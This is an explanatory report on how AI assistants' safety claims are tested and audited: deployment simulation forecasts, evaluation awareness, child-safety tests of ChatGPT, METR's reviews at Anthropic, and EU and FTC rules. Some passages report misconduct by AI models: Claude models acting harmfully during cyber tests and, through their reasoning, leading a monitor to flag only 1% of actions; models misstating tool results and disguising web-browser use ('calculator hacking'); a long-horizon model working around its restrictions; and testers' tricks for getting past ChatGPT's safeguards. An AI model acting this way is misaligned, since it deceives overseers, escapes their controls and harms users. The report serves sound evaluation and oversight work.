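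An automated auditor tried to provoke harmful actions, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside tests, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models misbehave in use. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model also expressed a correct belief that something about the situation was fake. The results are good evidence that the newer models behave better in this simulation, but weaker evidence about what they would do on a real network. Anthropic considers harmful actions like these unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

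The assessment also shows that an AI grader can be misled by the reasoning of the model it grades. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the activity as simulated and therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A bank's grader could be misled in the same way by an assistant that explained why leaving out a fee was acceptable, so the bank should check some conversations with the explanations removed.

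### Replaying real conversations with a new model

One way to make tests more realistic is to take them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** OpenAI picks random user messages from recent conversations with its current model, after removing identifying information. It keeps the conversation up to each of those messages and discards the rest.
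2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. **Forecast.** OpenAI fixes the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and measures how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new model after release.
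5. **Check.** After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Most release tests lack the last step, which can prove the forecast wrong. But this step doesn't check the grader. If the grader misses the same violations before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

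The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned conduct such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The sample left out business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not hold for those.

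### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from deployment simulation with forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

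The gap is large, but the percentages are based on only 13 cases, of which deployment simulation predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content. The old and new models both passed every test there, so the prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

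OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast rates of misbehaviour and the rates after release, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and category. Some kinds of misbehaviour occurred less than once in 100,000 replies and others hundreds of times, so a method can achieve a high correlation just by telling common failures from rare ones. The median error, a factor of 1.5, is more informative. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be forecast as 15 or about 6.7.

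A harder test is whether deployment simulation predicts better than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that it would for GPT-5.4, and the data did not support it. The simulation's forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where the rate changed less.

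These examples show how much the forecasts varied in quality. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
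| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the behaviour became about three times as common. An operator relying on this forecast would have released the model believing it had almost solved the problem.

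To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without those, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. The fix should improve later forecasts, but OpenAI has to show that with another release.

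Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the forecast that required no extra work look worse than it was. Correcting this one entry turned a small average advantage for deployment simulation into a small disadvantage. They also corrected the forecasts based on difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes. Deployment simulation still beat the corrected forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result should not count as confirmation. Their openness about the errors and the late corrections makes the study more credible.

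In a retrospective test, the automated audit detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared, so OpenAI could have found it before release. This is the only case in which the method found a new problem, and the behaviour was relatively common in that model.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues tested whether replaying real conversations reduces evaluation awareness by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI reports a similar rate, 5.1%, for replayed conversations. The conventional tests were easy to spot because of their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the production conversations that the model mistook for tests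 involved people trying it out or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar difference. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, it explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. It discussed who might be overseeing or grading the model in 62% and 76% of runs in the same two groups, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on all three measures.

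This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look more realistic than conventional tests, but the experiment used GPT-5.2 to continue its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect the difference.

Li and colleagues investigated this possibility with models from several companies. They found that whether other models judged a conversation to be real depended partly on which model had written it. Conversations written by Claude models generally seemed the most realistic. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages did not remove the effect. The problem is probably smaller when a company takes conversations from one of its models and replays them with a similar one, as OpenAI does. It could be larger for a bank that switches from one developer's model to another's.

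### A version for outsiders

Only operators have recent production traffic, but outsiders can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 published with their users' consent. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three GPT-5 models. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

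An outsider could therefore get a useful answer about whether a kind of misbehaviour affects about one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but probably not about whether a new model is slightly safer than the old one.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full written reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Leaving out the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a bigger obstacle in a related analysis. Errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained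 only a greeting.

Public conversations make it possible to compare companies that will never share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also ranked, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios aimed at serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring ordinary failures, such as inventing facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

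The bank is better placed than most outsiders to test a new model because it has its own traffic. Before switching, it could replay 50,000 recent conversations with the new model and grade the replies against its rule on loan costs. At the current prevalence of 0.025%, it should expect 12 or 13 violations, so it would notice if the new model left out fees five times as often but not if it did so 20% more often. Replaying only conversations that mention a loan would give it far more useful cases for the same effort. It should also replay some of them with the old model to check that the simulation reproduces the known rate.

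### Rare failures, new tools and changed traffic

Deployment simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI says that its method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that affects one conversation in ten million would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. OpenAI therefore treats the method as a complement to red-teaming, which can concentrate on a rare and dangerous situation without waiting for it to occur in use. Estimating the probability of rare events from a model's token probabilities could also help, as could weighted sampling, which Williams and colleagues suggest.

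Tools cause a different problem, because a test that repeats past tasks could also repeat their real effects. If the bank's assistant could transfer money, the bank couldn't let an untested model repeat last month's transfers. It would have to simulate the payment system, including its errors and delays. OpenAI tried simulating tools with about 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents, using a second AI model to invent the tools' responses. Another model was given pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that realistic simulation is possible in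 one company's coding work, where OpenAI had unusually complete records.

Even a perfect simulation of the old traffic may not resemble the new traffic. If the assistant has never been able to transfer money, few customers will have asked it to. Once it can, people, including fraudsters, will send requests that have no equivalent in the records. OpenAI's method also generates only one new reply, so it does not capture how people adapt during a conversation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

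Traffic also changes without a new model or tool. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions. A forecast based on the bank's November conversations could therefore be wrong for January even if the bank changed nothing. Recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay.

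An operator can learn some of what tests miss about new abilities by starting with a small, closely watched release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model that can work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model worked around restrictions in ways that the existing release tests had not captured. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

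The bank could introduce transfers in the same way. It might start with 200 employees who volunteer their own accounts, limit each transfer to £50 and have a person approve each payment. If the assistant handled 5,000 requests without a serious error, the bank could use the rule of three to estimate that the error rate for similar requests is below 0.06%. But employees know what the assistant is supposed to do and have no reason to steal from their own accounts, so the bank would still need its red team to play the son who wants his mother's savings.

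## What outside auditors can verify at each level of access

The bank wrote its assistant's rules, set up the grader and chose the red team, so a sceptical customer still has to rely on the bank's honesty for most of the results. An external audit reduces that reliance by an amount that depends mainly on what the auditor can see.

| Auditor's access | What the auditor could confirm at the bank | What would stay hidden |
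|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer account | That the assistant has left out a loan fee at least once | How often this happens to real customers |
| The published figures and the records behind them | That the bank sampled 50,000 conversations, flagged ten and reported both numbers correctly | Whether the rules cover the harms that matter |
| Internal evidence and staff | Whether the bank's own staff doubted the figures, or left out worse ones | Anything the bank never recorded or declines to show |

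### Tests with ordinary accounts

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, pose as a particular kind of user and keep the replies. Testers who do this don't need the operator's permission, and the operator has no say over what they publish.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, tested ChatGPT with simulated children for its November 2026 report *Safety Not Found*. CCDH judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and 82% when its researchers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis, but CCDH found that this almost never happened.

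One such letter disproves the claim that ChatGPT's safeguards always protect children. CCDH argues that OpenAI should meet that standard because "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once", and readers who agree don't need the percentages to judge whether OpenAI meets it.

The 41% is the share of ChatGPT's replies that were harmful when researchers asked questions chosen to test its safeguards. It is not the chance that a child who uses ChatGPT will get a harmful reply. If one in 1,000 of teenagers' conversations resembled those questions, and ChatGPT gave harmful replies in 41% of them, the rate over all their conversations would be 0.041%. If one in 100 did, the rate would be 0.41%. An outside tester can't tell which is closer, because only OpenAI can see what teenagers ask.

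Like an attack success rate, the share of harmful answers depends on the mix of questions. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 10% of general questions about self-harm and 72% of requests for a goodbye letter, the overall share would be 41% if the two were equally common and about 60% if four in five were letter requests.

CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes an earlier test that shows how researchers arrive at such a share. They invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or alcohol and drugs. They sent every prompt 20 times through the API, the connection that programmers use, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but doesn't test new kinds of question. If the 1,200 replies were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.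 If all 20 replies to each prompt got the same verdict, there would be only 60 independent results and the margin would be about 13 points. Replies through the API may also lack safeguards that the ChatGPT app has.

For the same reasons, the fall from 53% to 41% can be read as a measured improvement only if CCDH used the same prompts, route into the model and definition of harm both times. OpenAI responded to the earlier test by saying it was working on ChatGPT's ability to identify emotional distress, but did not directly address the findings, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat.

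For its October 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI had announced in August as having stronger built-in protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, while others failed and some got worse after the launch. A before-and-after comparison is more informative than a single percentage because an unusually hard prompt is equally hard both times. However, it can't separate the effect of the new version from the effects of other changes OpenAI made in those weeks.

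The dispute over missing parental alerts is harder to resolve from outside. Testers received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. If alerts reached parents half the time, independently for each account, the chance of 12 accounts all producing none would be one in 4,096. But if the parental controls were not yet active, as OpenAI suggested, the failures had a common cause and count as only one piece of evidence. OpenAI's records of when each account's controls became active would settle the dispute, but an outsider with an ordinary account can't see them.

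Ordinary accounts are better suited to checking promises about procedure. In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's web form for EU users. OpenAI answered one report in 20. The testers experienced what a real user would, and they didn't need to know how often teenagers ask about self-harm. They could see which reports went unanswered, but not whether anyone at OpenAI had read them. A consumer group could check the bank's complaints procedure in the same way.

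### Access to the figures

An accountant who can see the operator's records can check whether the operator calculated its published numbers correctly, which no outside tester can do. Meta commissioned the accounting firm EY to check its quarterly report on content that breaks its rules for the last three months of 2021. EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, dated May 2022.

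EY examined two assertions by Meta's management, that Meta had effective internal controls over preparing the report, such as procedures to prevent or catch mistakes, and that it had calculated the metrics according to its own stated criteria. EY concluded that both assertions were "fairly stated, in all material respects". In accounting, an error is material if it is large enough to affect the judgement of someone relying on the figures. EY sought "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

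EY's opinion therefore gives readers good reason to believe that Meta didn't invent its numbers or make large mistakes in adding them up. The opinion doesn't cover Meta's policies, or how Meta identified, labelled and acted on content that broke them. The examination also excluded the appendix in which Meta describes its methods.

EY's opinion on Meta's figures does not cover how Meta decides what counts as a violation, the step that most affects the violation rate. To estimate prevalence, Meta samples views of content and has at least two people label each item under its guidelines, with a third to settle disagreements. If the guidelines omitted a new slur, every reviewer could label posts containing it as acceptable, Meta could count those labels correctly, and EY could still give the same opinion. EY also cautions that different but acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially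 different results.

Even correct labels and sums don't show that a platform is safe. Meta reported a "proactive rate" of 95.9% for hate speech on Facebook. This is the share of the hate speech Meta acted on that it found before a user reported it, not the share of all hate speech that its systems catch. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Meta removes 100, of which it found 96 before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 96%, even though 900 hateful messages are still online.

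The prevalence figure comes closer to what users experience. Meta estimated that hate speech made up 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook. Someone who saw 300 posts a day would see hate speech about once every 11 to 17 days if it were spread evenly, but a member of a targeted group might see it far more often. For child sexual exploitation, Meta acted on 19.8 million pieces of content on Facebook but published no prevalence figure, so auditors who review only the published figures can't verify how often users saw it.

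At the bank, an accountant with the same brief could confirm that ten flags in 50,000 conversations is a rate of 0.02%. The audit would be more useful if the accountant also checked that the records are complete, by comparing the number of conversations in the app's own logs with the number available for sampling. If the app had logged 2 million and the archive held 1.94 million, the bank would have to explain the missing 60,000.

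The accountant could also have specialists regrade the conversations in the bank's sample that include a loan recommendation, without seeing the bank's verdicts. There are about 1,000 of these, and they should contain all of the estimated 12 or 13 violations. The specialists could expect to find about five that the grader had missed. Violations are so rare that regrading conversations chosen at random would waste most of the effort.

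### Access to internal evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out several reviews at Anthropic in 2026, some with extensive access to internal data. The reviews concern severe risks, and the most recent ones deal with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report doesn't assess everyday conduct, so a bank that uses Claude for its assistant couldn't cite METR's reviews as evidence that borrowers get complete information. The reviews do show what an outsider can learn from internal evidence, and on what terms.

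Auditors with internal access can find that a sound conclusion rests on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, but agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

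An operator can also discover its own mistakes while preparing for a review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the last of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and identified three incidents. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan, so the result of the wider search depends on Claude's recall as a grader.

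Some checks require inside access because a tester with an ordinary account cannot reach the systems being tested. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

### Who decides what METR may publish

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic differ from one review to the next. Anthropic announced the newest terms on 15 October, but two reviews published after that date were done under older terms.

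| | Review published 20 October | Assessment published 5 November | Employee-like access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal Risk Report alone | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and about 15 interviews | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information | No veto; can redact only in narrow categories set in advance |
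| What readers learn about redactions | There were none | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing | METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and report that Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. A veto can affect the public record even if it was not used on any published review. If a company blocked one critical review in five, the four published reviews could each truthfully state that the company had removed nothing.

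METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on much more evidence but could publish much less of it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised the staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered strongest, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

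METR could say where a redaction mattered, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledged that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. The commentator Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company said in its public August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.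 The public statement was true, but only someone with both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion review of the same date, contains a more consequential disagreement. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

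Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists some of the categories in which Anthropic can still require redactions, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. The first two are routine, but Anthropic could interpret the third narrowly or broadly, so METR's right to criticise a redaction publicly is an important safeguard.

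### Is METR independent enough?

The fullest statement of the critics' case is by the blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, whose answer is no. The essay followed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators such as METR in AI companies, for which Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges argues that the comparison fails for several reasons:

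- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, meaning use of their models, which the companies otherwise sell.
- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme.
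- It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which no bank can do to its regulator.

Anthropic agrees that independence matters. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. It also says they need expertise in how evaluations can mislead, and much of that expertise is in the small community whose social ties trouble the critics. METR reports that it took no payment for the November assessment and used the free tokens mostly for data analysis. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need for Anthropic's money, but this doesn't answer the objection about where some of its funding comes from.

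METR's published criticism is the best evidence that it doesn't just write what Anthropic wants. METR called the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate and suggested that a warning threshold might have been crossed unnoticed, which a compliant reviewer would be unlikely to do. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review tested what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

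The objections about staffing and authority are stronger, and METR partly concedes them by not claiming to be an auditor or to provide meaningful oversight. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of work for one person, which is enough to examine a specific argument closely but not to monitor everything a company of thousands does. During the November assessment, Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

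Control over the text has also varied. METR (2026) notes that it drafted the summary of its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR signed off on the final version. Judging how independent such a statement is therefore requires knowing the terms of the review as well as who the reviewer was.

### Trading access for independence

CCDH and Common Sense Media needed nothing from OpenAI, so OpenAI had no leverage over them, but they couldn't look at its records. METR saw far more at Anthropic, on terms that Anthropic had agreed to and could decline to renew. Deep access also creates a security risk because thieves can target an evaluator who holds a company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing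 sensitive.

An auditor that is independent of the operator can still have a stake in the result. CCDH campaigns for stricter rules and says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it gains from finding failures, much as OpenAI gains from their absence. Both should publish their prompts, replies and grading rules so that others can repeat the tests. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly says of embedded evaluators that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

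An operator can also limit how much secrecy weakens an audit. Suppose the bank lets its auditor pick 1,000 loan conversations at random. The bank may blank out names and account numbers, but it must declare every conversation it withholds entirely. If it withholds ten and the auditor finds three violations in the other 990, the sample contains between three and 13 violations. Readers who don't trust the bank's reasons for withholding the ten can assume the figure is 13. This range can be calculated because the bank's claim is a count. METR's redacted evidence was of many kinds and open to several interpretations, so nobody can put a similar limit on how much it might have changed the conclusions.

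The law can make access independent of the operator's goodwill. Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment, and suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress subpoena the full version. In the EU, the AI Act gives the European Commission standing powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

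Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the supplier. It can evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to judge whether the supplier is complying with its obligations, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A supplier that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

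A supplier can't withdraw this access when it dislikes the findings, which answers the critics' main objection to voluntary evaluation. But the Commission will use it to check whether the supplier has met its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and managing systemic risks. It could inspect the model behind the bank's assistant, find that the supplier had met every duty, and still not learn what the assistant tells customers about loan fees, because that also depends on the bank's instructions, filters and product database.

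### Should auditors certify AI systems?

A certificate is an independent body's statement that a system meets a published standard. Its main benefit is that one examination can serve thousands of people who could never carry out their own. A borrower can't audit the bank's assistant, and neither can a small credit union that wants to buy the same product. If the certifier also sets the tests, the operator can't choose the easiest ones. A company that could lose its certificate also has a reason to maintain its standards between examinations. SE Gyges would rather have a legal agreement with a professional auditor whose powers the company can't revoke than the arrangement with METR.

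In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Cotra notes that companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra sees value in outside evaluators but wants the evidence itself to be public, because people need to inspect evaluators' judgements to develop standards from them.

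The objection is much weaker for the bank's rule on loan costs. The product database contains the right answer, two competent people will usually agree on whether a reply included it, and the claim has a numerical limit, so a certificate for that rule could be worth having. But Cotra's problem would apply fully to a certificate of "ethical behaviour", because there is no settled method for checking a competence claim and people disagree about what the standard should be.

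Even narrow certificates can take too long to issue. EY signed its opinion on Meta's figures 18 weeks after the quarter ended, and METR's assessment took more than 11 weeks. If the bank releases a new version of its assistant every two months, an audit at either pace would certify a version that customers no longer use. The certifier could instead annually approve the bank's method of sampling and grading, and regrade a small random sample within days of each release. It would suspend the certificate if it found a serious rise in violations.

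People may also read more into a certificate than it covers. EY spent much of its short opinion on Meta explaining what the opinion didn't cover, but few Facebook users will read it. An "independently audited" badge in the bank's app would give customers even less information. The certifier could require the bank to print the finding next to the badge: in November 2026, version 4.1 left out part of the cost in about one in 80 conversations where it recommended a loan.

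## How regulators and courts test companies' safety claims

Consumer protection agencies can also test an operator's figures. They mainly examine what the operator told the public, and they can legally demand the evidence behind it. They don't need the inspection powers that the EU has over AI suppliers, because they are testing the operator's own advertising.

### Evidence before the claim

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive advertising. The FTC (1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim, meaning one that facts could show to be true or false, before publishing it. A company that makes such a claim also implies that it has grounds for it, and customers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there were none.

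A company can therefore break this rule with a claim that turns out to be true. Suppose the bank advertised a violation rate of 0.02% in October and graded its first sample in November. It would have had no basis for the figure in October, even if the sample confirmed it exactly. The FTC may take later evidence into account when it decides whether a case is worth bringing or how strict an order should be, but that evidence doesn't excuse the company. (The bank lends in pounds, so US advertising law probably doesn't cover it, but the rule is still a useful test of its claims.)

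The evidence a company needs for a claim depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises a particular level of support, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that much. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about safety features, which need scientific evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. A violation rate from a grader that nobody had checked against human judgement would probably not meet this standard. An industry body's seal of approval would not automatically protect the company either, because the FTC makes its own assessment.

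### Implied claims and opinions

Advertisements often suggest more than they state. The FTC (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It considers the whole advertisement, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", and fine print may not correct a misleading headline. If reasonable customers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. It isn't liable for outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

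Suppose the bank printed "Only 0.02% of conversations break our rules" above a picture of a couple signing a loan agreement. The figure is the bank's real measured rate, but a borrower could reasonably read it as the chance of being given incomplete loan costs. When the assistant recommends a loan, that chance is about one in 80, roughly 60 times what the advertisement implies.

A claim that an AI system is "ethical" is harder to challenge than a claim that it is "safe". The FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims, honest opinions whose source and limits customers understand, or puffery (exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously). "Our assistant behaves ethically" on its own might count as opinion. The FTC can still challenge it if the company doesn't hold that opinion, misrepresents its basis, or words it so that customers reasonably take it as fact. "Safe" is more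 likely to sound factual, particularly to a parent choosing a product for a child, and the FTC presumes that safety matters to customers.

An ethical claim is much easier to test when it includes a number. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised that its product had "zero gender or racial bias". This is a claim about fairness that a company can check by measurement. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for the claim, and the company settled.

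### A 98% accuracy claim

The FTC applied the rule to an AI performance figure in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. In tests, the tool was around 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI. Even if it did reach 98% on academic essays, most customers could have learned very little from that figure about its accuracy on their own text.

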